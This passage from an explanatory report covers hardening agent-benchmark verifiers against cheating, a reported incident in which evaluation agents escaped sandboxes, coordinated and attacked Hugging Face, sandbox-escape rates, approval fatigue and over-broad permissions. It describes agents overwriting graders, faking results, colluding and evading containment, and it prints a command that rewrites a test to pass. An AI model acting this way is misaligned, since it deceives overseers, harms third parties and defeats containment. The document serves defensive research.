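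The loop had nearly corrected this by itself. In round 11, a fixer that was importing shared repairs tried an honest solution, saw it fail, and narrowed the block. But later rounds imported the broad version again from tasks whose fixers had not made that check, so the shared store could spread mistakes as well as repairs. The headline result depends on a correction made after the run, when the researchers showed the fixer that honest solutions were failing and had it relax two of the defences. The verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and 92% of Opus 4.7's, and attack success stayed at zero.

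The Terminal-Bench run did use a solver model, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. On one task, repairing a logistic regression, the fixer added a check that compared the agent's calculation with a reference. This caught agents that faked a result, but it also rejected honest agents that had added regularisation, a common technique that changes the calculation. Hardening Terminal-Bench reduced the success rate of attacks using documented exploits by about 11 percentage points, about as much as it reduced honest success. The trade-off was better against attackers without hints, whose success fell by 22 points.

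Some tasks have no good repair, however much a fixer edits the verifier. One such task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. The verifier runs inside a container and has no access to the underlying disk, so it cannot distinguish overwriting from ordinary deletion.

### Separating the grader first

Zeng and colleagues, whose team includes most of the June researchers, changed the order of work by separating the grading before running the loop. In the loop, the fixer can edit both the tests and the list of files that the grader receives. Its repairs also face more checks. A reviewer model looks for repairs that weaken the tests or change the task, the verifier must accept every saved honest solution, and a fresh solver must complete the task without having seen those solutions.

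GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds. Stronger models then attacked each task three times under each of three conditions. In the first, they had only the task and an instruction to cheat. In the second, they also had descriptions of the eight documented exploits. In the third, they could read the current verifier's source code and the list of files it would receive. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

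| What Opus 5 had | Original tasks | After separate grading | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's source | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Most of the improvement in the first two rows comes from separating the grader from the agent. This is especially effective against the documented exploits, which rely on the two sharing a machine. After the separation, Opus 5 did worse when given the exploits than when given no hints, perhaps because it spent its attempts on tricks that no longer worked. A developer who tests a new barrier only with known attacks is therefore likely to overrate it.

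Separation barely helped once Opus 5 could read the source. It stopped the model from tampering with the grader from outside, but the model still succeeded 96% of the time through the submitted files, the one channel a designer can't close.

### What the last row says about impossibility

Whether an outcome is structurally impossible depends on what the scaffold permits, not on what the agent knows. The first and last rows use the same tasks and verifiers, so an attack that works in the last row was also available in the first, but the agent failed to find it. Showing Opus 5 the source raised success from 12% to 63%, so the hardened barrier had not made cheating impossible.

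With the source visible, Opus 5 cheated at least once in three attempts on 73 of the 102 hardened tasks (71.6%). Without hints, it cheated on only 18. A developer who relied on attacks without hints would have passed the other 84 tasks as secure, but at least 55 of those could be cheated on. The 29 tasks on which Opus 5 failed to cheat even with the source visible might be impossible to cheat on, but three failed attempts can't establish that.

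Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers being ignorant of how it works, a principle they called *open design*. Most of the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks fail that standard. The hardening is still useful, because most agents will never see the verifier, and in that situation it cut successful attacks from 70% to 12%. But it works only while the verifier stays secret. Many benchmarks publish their verifiers, so an agent with internet access may be able to look them up, and a model may have seen them in training. A more capable agent might also guess what the tests check without reading them, in which case the last row is a rough forecast of what will happen to the first.

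In this experiment, the weak model Luna's repairs partly held against all three stronger attackers. With the source visible, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 82% to 49%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 83% to 40%, and Opus 5's from 99% to 63%. Opus 5 was the most successful cheater both before and after hardening. All of these models were available at about the same time, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same verifiers would hold against a model from two years later.

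Two other benchmarks provide evidence about shared verifiers. SETA is a large, varied collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The table again shows the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded, on the original tasks and after both separation and the loop.

| Benchmark | No hints, original | No hints, hardened | Source visible, original | Source visible, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
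| KernelBench, 53 tasks | 93.1% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 81.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, 102 tasks | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | 90.1% | 35.1% | 98.9% | 74.2% |

Without hints, hardening works best where every task has the same verifier and worst where the tasks vary most, as the June result would suggest. When attackers can see the verifier's source, KernelBench goes from the safest benchmark to the least safe. Its verifier has to run the submitted code to time it, which gives hostile code a chance to interfere. Because all the tasks share a verifier, one remaining flaw may also make every task exploitable. The 0% in June came from attackers who could not read the verifier, so it is not evidence that KernelBench is fully hardened.

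### Repairing after every attack

The Astropy task shows how one repair exposes the next flaw. After the hacker disabled the tests' comparison function, the fixer wrote a new one. The hacker's code found and overwrote that function while the tests were running, so the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers for the tested cases, skipped tests, or ended the program early, and the fixer made another repair each time.

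A developer might prefer to collect a lot of attacks first and then repair everything once. Zeng and colleagues tried this too, starting from the same separated tasks. They gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each and then made a single repair. In the Astropy case, this repair left the vulnerable comparison function in place, because none of the collected attacks had needed it. When Opus 5 later attacked with the source visible, it beat the single repair in three attempts out of three and the loop's version in none. (Zero out of three is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%.)

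Across all 102 tasks, attacks by Opus 5 with the source succeeded 83% of the time after a single repair that had passed the checks for honest solutions, and 63% of the time after the full loop. The paper's discussion instead compares the loop with a single repair that skipped those checks, after which attacks succeeded 73% of the time. The first comparison seems fairer, because the unchecked repair accepted 83% of honest solutions and the loop accepted 91%. Both methods could use the same maximum number of attacks, but the loop made many more repairs and cost about six times as much to run.

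The loop's gains slowed quickly. Without hints, Opus 5's success rate fell from 30% to 18% in the first two rounds and to 13% by the fifth, but the next ten rounds lowered it by only one more point. With the source visible, the success rate was still falling by about half a point to a point per round when the experiment stopped, so it is not known where it would level off.

One KernelBench task gives more reason to think the patching can end. The agent had to write faster code for averaging a large array. The hacker first overwrote the stored correct answers with zeros and submitted zeros. After one repair it read the stored answers, and after another it altered the reference program. Next it returned correct results when the verifier checked them and zeros when the verifier was only timing, so the fixer made the verifier check every timed result. The hacker then computed the right answer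 once and kept returning it, which worked because the timed runs all used the same input. The fixer supplied a new input for every run, and the next three attacks failed.

In Arbital's terms, the last two repairs moved the verifier closer to an exact definition of the job, which is to compute the right average quickly every time. A job like "fix this library" is much harder to define exactly.

Each repair also needs checking. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks on the fixer, Opus 5's honest success fell from 91% to 71%, with most of the loss in the first two rounds. Attack success with the source visible also fell, from 63% to 58%, so the unchecked verifiers looked more secure, but this drop was much smaller than the loss in honest success. Removing any one check lowered honest success by at most four points, probably because the other two caught most of the same bad repairs.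 Even with all three checks, hardening can noticeably reduce honest success, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SETA, where the rate fell from 93% to 85%.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In those experiments, researchers ordered agents to cheat. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got through a real sandbox without such an order. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published in August, describe the incident in detail.

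OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The sandboxes blocked the internet and were meant to keep the agents apart, but they let all the agents use a shared internal service for installing software. The agents got internet access through previously unknown flaws in that service. According to METR, about 1,200 agents also found a way to exchange messages through it, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

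This incident is evidence about barriers because nobody had weakened the sandbox on purpose, and OpenAI had tested and validated it. The gap was in a service that the sandbox deliberately permitted, so the list of allowed destinations was working as intended. Agents also kept searching after one route was closed. OpenAI's security team had noticed a problem in early July, blocked a route and rebuilt the service, but agents regained internet access on the day OpenAI lists the rebuilding as complete. Sceptics had predicted this in thought experiments, and here it happened in a working company's infrastructure.

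The number of agents also made the barrier weaker than a test on one agent would suggest. If each of 1,200 independent agents had only a 0.1% chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one would find one is about 70%. If agents can share what they find, the rest can then use the same gap. Keeping agents apart therefore helps protect the sandbox's other barriers, but in this case the separation failed first.

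Much of the incident also concerns the agents' behaviour. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR says the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was accidentally impossible. In the model with three shortcuts, honest work on such a task takes more effort than any shortcut, however many routes the developer closes, so only an agent willing to stop will not try to get past the barrier. Some agents read the messages, concluded that the attack was wrong, and declined to join.

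The agents were trying to get a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the benchmark's published paper and code, and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack. They did a good deal of the damage while trying to get past the check they expected. They had also read the scorer's source code, as attackers can in the last condition of the hardening studies, but it was the wrong version.

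OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt, which the July evaluations had not used. In the formula, this is a large change in *a* with the same model. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

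Neither account gives a rate for g or for a. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on about a week of activity, and had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material. They did not try to confirm OpenAI's account. The incident shows that agents can escape a sandbox that had passed its tests, but not how often they would.

### Sandboxes that were weak or missing

Some other escapes are much weaker evidence of how well barriers hold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The prompt said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected. Claude had no barrier to get past, so these cases resemble the oxygen regulator with the broken pin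 more than the Hugging Face break-in. They are also hard to interpret as evidence about behaviour, because Claude had been told that its targets were not real. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

In a smaller incident, a barrier did fail. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the severity as low.

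Anthropic also measures behaviour directly by testing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results from November. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Because the sandbox was weak by design, the difference reflects the models' behaviour, not how secure a sandbox is or how able each model is to escape one. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for security work, so in this test a more capable model exploited the weaknesses less often.

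A model may often reach outside its sandbox even if it rarely misuses what it finds there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help. Pogorelec's figures may come from the same test. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier ones. An agent that looks outside and goes no further does little harm, but it has still found a gap that a later agent with a different aim could use.

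O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried three remedies: telling the model the sandbox's rules, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and having a separate system check actions before they run. Simple measures of this kind reduced how often the model reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, enough to cut a rate of 25% to 1%. The first two leave every gap open and affect only *a*, by changing what the agent tries to do. They are easy to add and apparently very effective, but they depend on the agent continuing to cooperate.

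The rates from weakened sandboxes may not carry over to ordinary work. The scenarios are unusually tempting, so the rates should overstate the problem. But Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% rate is too low. Suspicion doesn't always lead to good behaviour, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation and did it for the sake of the score.

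## What barriers cost, and how people loosen them

People also disagree about whether a barrier that works in a test will keep working in everyday use. Researchers usually test a barrier on agents in an environment where nobody has a reason to switch it off, but a developer with a deadline often has one. Once a user disables a sandbox, it no longer restricts the agent. German machine operators and American nurses both bypassed devices whose purpose they mostly accepted.

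### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt stops the agent until the user clicks, but it protects the user only if the user reads it. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so someone who reads carefully finds nothing wrong many times in a row and gradually learns to click without reading. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue*.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests probably deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they can say no when they have something substantial to judge.

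Anthropic also ran a coding experiment with 1,053 paid testers, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers and may have been less careful. That doesn't easily explain why they did worse later in a session, though testers who had long sessions may have differed in other ways.

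In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more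 likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish causes, but telling developers about the risks looks like an unpromising remedy.

### What a fall in prompts doesn't measure

One response is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands that stayed inside the sandbox could run without approval.

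This figure measures the drop in permission prompts, though people sometimes quote it as a measure of safety. A user who turned off every permission check would cut prompts by 100%. We also can't tell from the figure whether the missing prompts would have caught anything, what the agents did inside the sandbox, or whether users read the remaining 16% more carefully. They might read more carefully, because if the sandbox cuts a session's prompts from 60 to about 10, the user stays in the range where Anthropic's testers did least badly. Nobody seems to have tested this.

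Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Users have much easier ways to stop permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

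Some of those sessions may have run in a container, where skipping prompts is reasonable. Trust also grows with use. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, so part of the change may be a switch from approving each step to watching the work.

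Anthropic's newer response, auto mode, has a second model review the riskier actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and adding the human testers' review would have caught just six more. In an earlier evaluation, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had tried to exceed what the user authorised. Anthropic, which sells the product, is fairly frank about this figure and advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode makes a dangerous command much less likely to run, but still possible. That is probably still a large improvement for someone who has stopped reading prompts.

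### The policy's author

A sandbox enforces whatever its author wrote, including the mistakes. None of the enforcement research Rashidi surveyed studies an author who is short of time and grants more access than intended because a narrower grant takes more work. He thinks such errors are plausibly at least as large a source of real risk as enforcement failures, but this is still a guess, and he calls for a study of them.

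Here is how it could happen in the leap-year project. The agent keeps asking to run `python -m pytest tests/test_dates.py`. After the tenth prompt, the developer adds a rule, `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any shell command that begins with `python`. The agent can now run this without a prompt:

```sh
python -c "from pathlib import Path; p = Path('tests/test_dates.py'); p.write_text(p.read_text().replace('== 2', '== 1'))"
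```

The command rewrites the test to expect the wrong answer. The permission system correctly lets it through because it matches the rule. Perfect enforcement guarantees only that every action is one the policy grants. The damage comes from actions that the policy grants but its author didn't mean to grant, and better enforcement doesn't remove any of them. A rule allowing only the exact test command would have stopped the permission prompts just as well. A separate sandbox rule that made the tests read-only would also have blocked the write, so it helps to have two layers that don't share the same mistake.

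Rules like this are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly the same thing. (The wording leaves it unclear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.)

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan tested whether people write better rules in advance, without an agent waiting. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user wanted. One group approved actions individually, another had a model review them, and a third began by setting four standing rules. In the initial sample of 94 people, the standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach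 than individual approval did. With only 16 people in that group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points.

Salerno and colleagues explain that Yan's participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to a prompt. Those rules could work only as well as people's answers to the prompts. People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. The two groups saw different mixes of prompts, so this isn't evidence that writing rules made anyone careless.

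An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 may be a real example of an over-broad grant of permissions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that blamed Kiro, the company's coding agent. Amazon disputes this, saying that the disruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region and that the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same problem with any tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". If Amazon's version is right, the incident illustrates the problem of over-broad grants better than the newspaper's version would, because the fault lay in the permissions somebody had granted. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which gives a second person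 a chance to notice such a mistake.

### The seat-belt interlock

In the 1970s the United States put a forcing function into millions of cars, and it lasted about a year. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that from August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new 1974-model cars without automatic protection, such as air bags, to have an *ignition interlock*. The engine would not start unless the people in the front seats had pulled out or fastened their belts.

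The interlock replaced a buzzer and warning light that drivers had learned to defeat by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it. The interlock blocked those tricks by requiring the driver to sit down before fastening the belt. In a survey of 19 cities, about 67% of drivers in the 1974 models wore belts, compared with about 28% in the previous year's cars.

Then many drivers disconnected or bypassed the interlock, and belt use in these cars declined. Others complained to Congress, which in October 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. A short chime and a light replaced the interlock. When researchers tested this reminder in rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers wore their belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder.

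NHTSA had done very little testing with the drivers who would have to use the interlock. The Board could find only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars, which drivers are less likely to tamper with. Even so, a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car. According to Marist Poll, only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts at the time. So the interlock stopped most drivers from doing what they normally did, rather than catching an occasional lapse, and it stopped them even when they only wanted to idle the engine.

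The Board warns that when a device is intrusive enough, its actual effectiveness may fall to zero whatever its potential. This can be written as a product. If a barrier prevents a share e of shortcuts while it is on, and it is on for a share k of the work, it prevents

e × k

of them overall, assuming that people are equally likely to switch it off for any kind of work. Tests on agents measure e. A barrier that stops 90% of shortcuts but is off half the time prevents 45%, fewer than a barrier that stops 60% and stays on. The assumption is generous, since people probably switch barriers off most often on long, difficult tasks, where agents also have more reason to cheat.

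The backlash also outlasted the device. In the late 1990s NHTSA refused a request to require better reminders, partly because the 1974 law had left it without the authority. State laws, enforced by police, eventually changed drivers' habits. Observed belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992. This gives some support to changing behaviour rather than building barriers, although the laws relied on fines as well as persuasion.

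The comparison with software has limits, since an employer can lock an agent's settings for the whole company without winning a vote. But engineers who find the settings intolerable can argue for exceptions or use another tool, and over-broad permissions often come from such exceptions.

### The balance over 1,000 tasks

Stopping honest work is the other cost. The Reward Hacking Benchmark offers a way to estimate it, because Thaman measured both cheating and success before and after hardening. Applied to 1,000 tasks, the averages give:

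| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an exploit | 65 | 8 | 57 fewer |
| Successful runs | 832 | 828 | 4 fewer |

The estimate of 57 fewer runs with an exploit is fairly solid, with a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 66. The estimate of 4 fewer successes is not distinguishable from zero. If both estimates are right, the hardening is worth having unless losing one success is more than 14 times as bad as one run with an exploit.

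Even this may overstate the loss, because a run could both succeed and cheat, and the lost successes may have been ones the developer shouldn't have counted. Honest successes rose from 767 to 820 if every run with an exploit also succeeded, and fell from 832 to 828 if none did.

The trade-off depends on how often the agent would have cheated and how much honest work the barrier stops. The next table shows how many exploits hardening prevents for each success lost, assuming it always removes 87.7% of exploits, the benchmark's average. The loss of 110 successes per 1,000 tasks matches the drop when researchers repaired Terminal-Bench's verifiers in June, and the loss of 50 is an invented middle case.

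| Agent's cheating rate before hardening | 4 successes lost | 50 lost | 110 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 6.5% (benchmark average) | 14 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 30 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

A barrier that is clearly worthwhile for R1-Zero could do more harm than good for a model that rarely cheats. Whether a barrier is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. A company might accept losing ten routine bug fixes to prevent one deleted database, but not to prevent one special-cased test that a reviewer would have caught anyway.

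Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a check wrongly blocks a share q of honest tool calls, independently. An honest run of n calls then meets at least one false block with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The reviewing model in Anthropic's auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. The benchmark's honest runs have a median length of 12 calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. At those lengths, the model would block at least one harmless action in about 5% of standard runs and 9% of hard ones. Anthropic's fast first-stage filter, used alone, would block 8.5% of harmless actions and so affect 66% of standard runs and 87% of hard ones. At 200 calls, even the 0.4% rate would affect more than half of runs. False blocks probably cluster in certain runs, which would make these figures too high.

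If each false block ended the task, the 0.4% false-block rate would make about 47 of every 1,000 standard tasks end early, nearly as many as the 57 exploits that hardening prevents. Auto mode avoids most of these failures by returning the refusal to the agent with a reason and letting it try a safer approach. It stops and involves a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

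Asking a person about every call would be an even greater burden. A thousand standard tasks would produce about 12,000 prompts, or roughly 185 for each run that contained an exploit. Few people, however conscientious, could stay alert through that many.

### Design rules

The evidence best supports making the permitted route easier than the shortcut. If an agent needs to run tests, the developer can approve the exact test command in advance and provide a writable folder for experiments. If the network is closed, the dependencies should already be installed, because some agents that couldn't download packages invented them. The agent should also have a quick way to report a faulty test. These measures give the agent less reason to cheat and the developer less reason to loosen the barrier.

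Taking an answer key out of the agent's environment requires no attention from users, so they have no reason to undo it. Prompts can then be rare, and users have more attention for whole plans, merges, and actions that no backup can reverse. The prompt should show something a person can check. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs approved destructive commands or access to secrets less often, though more careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to reject such requests.

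Broad permissions should be harder to grant than narrow ones. A scaffold could suggest a rule that allows only the exact command by default, and make wider rules expire. Auto mode already sets aside rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code. For access to live systems, Amazon's requirement of a second reviewer seems worth the delay.

Where a check sits in the work also affects whether people accept it. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports a survey in which only 32% of people favoured an ignition interlock, while more than half preferred a gearshift interlock to other kinds. Most drivers fasten their belts after starting the engine, so a gearshift interlock would rarely interrupt them. The equivalent for a coding agent is to let it edit freely on its own branch, then check its work at the merge.

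Developers should test a barrier with the people who will use it, on their own projects, until the novelty wears off. They should record how many shortcuts it stops, how often it blocks honest work, how often people switch it off, and which exceptions people add. If many people request the same exception, the designer probably forgot to allow for a legitimate task.
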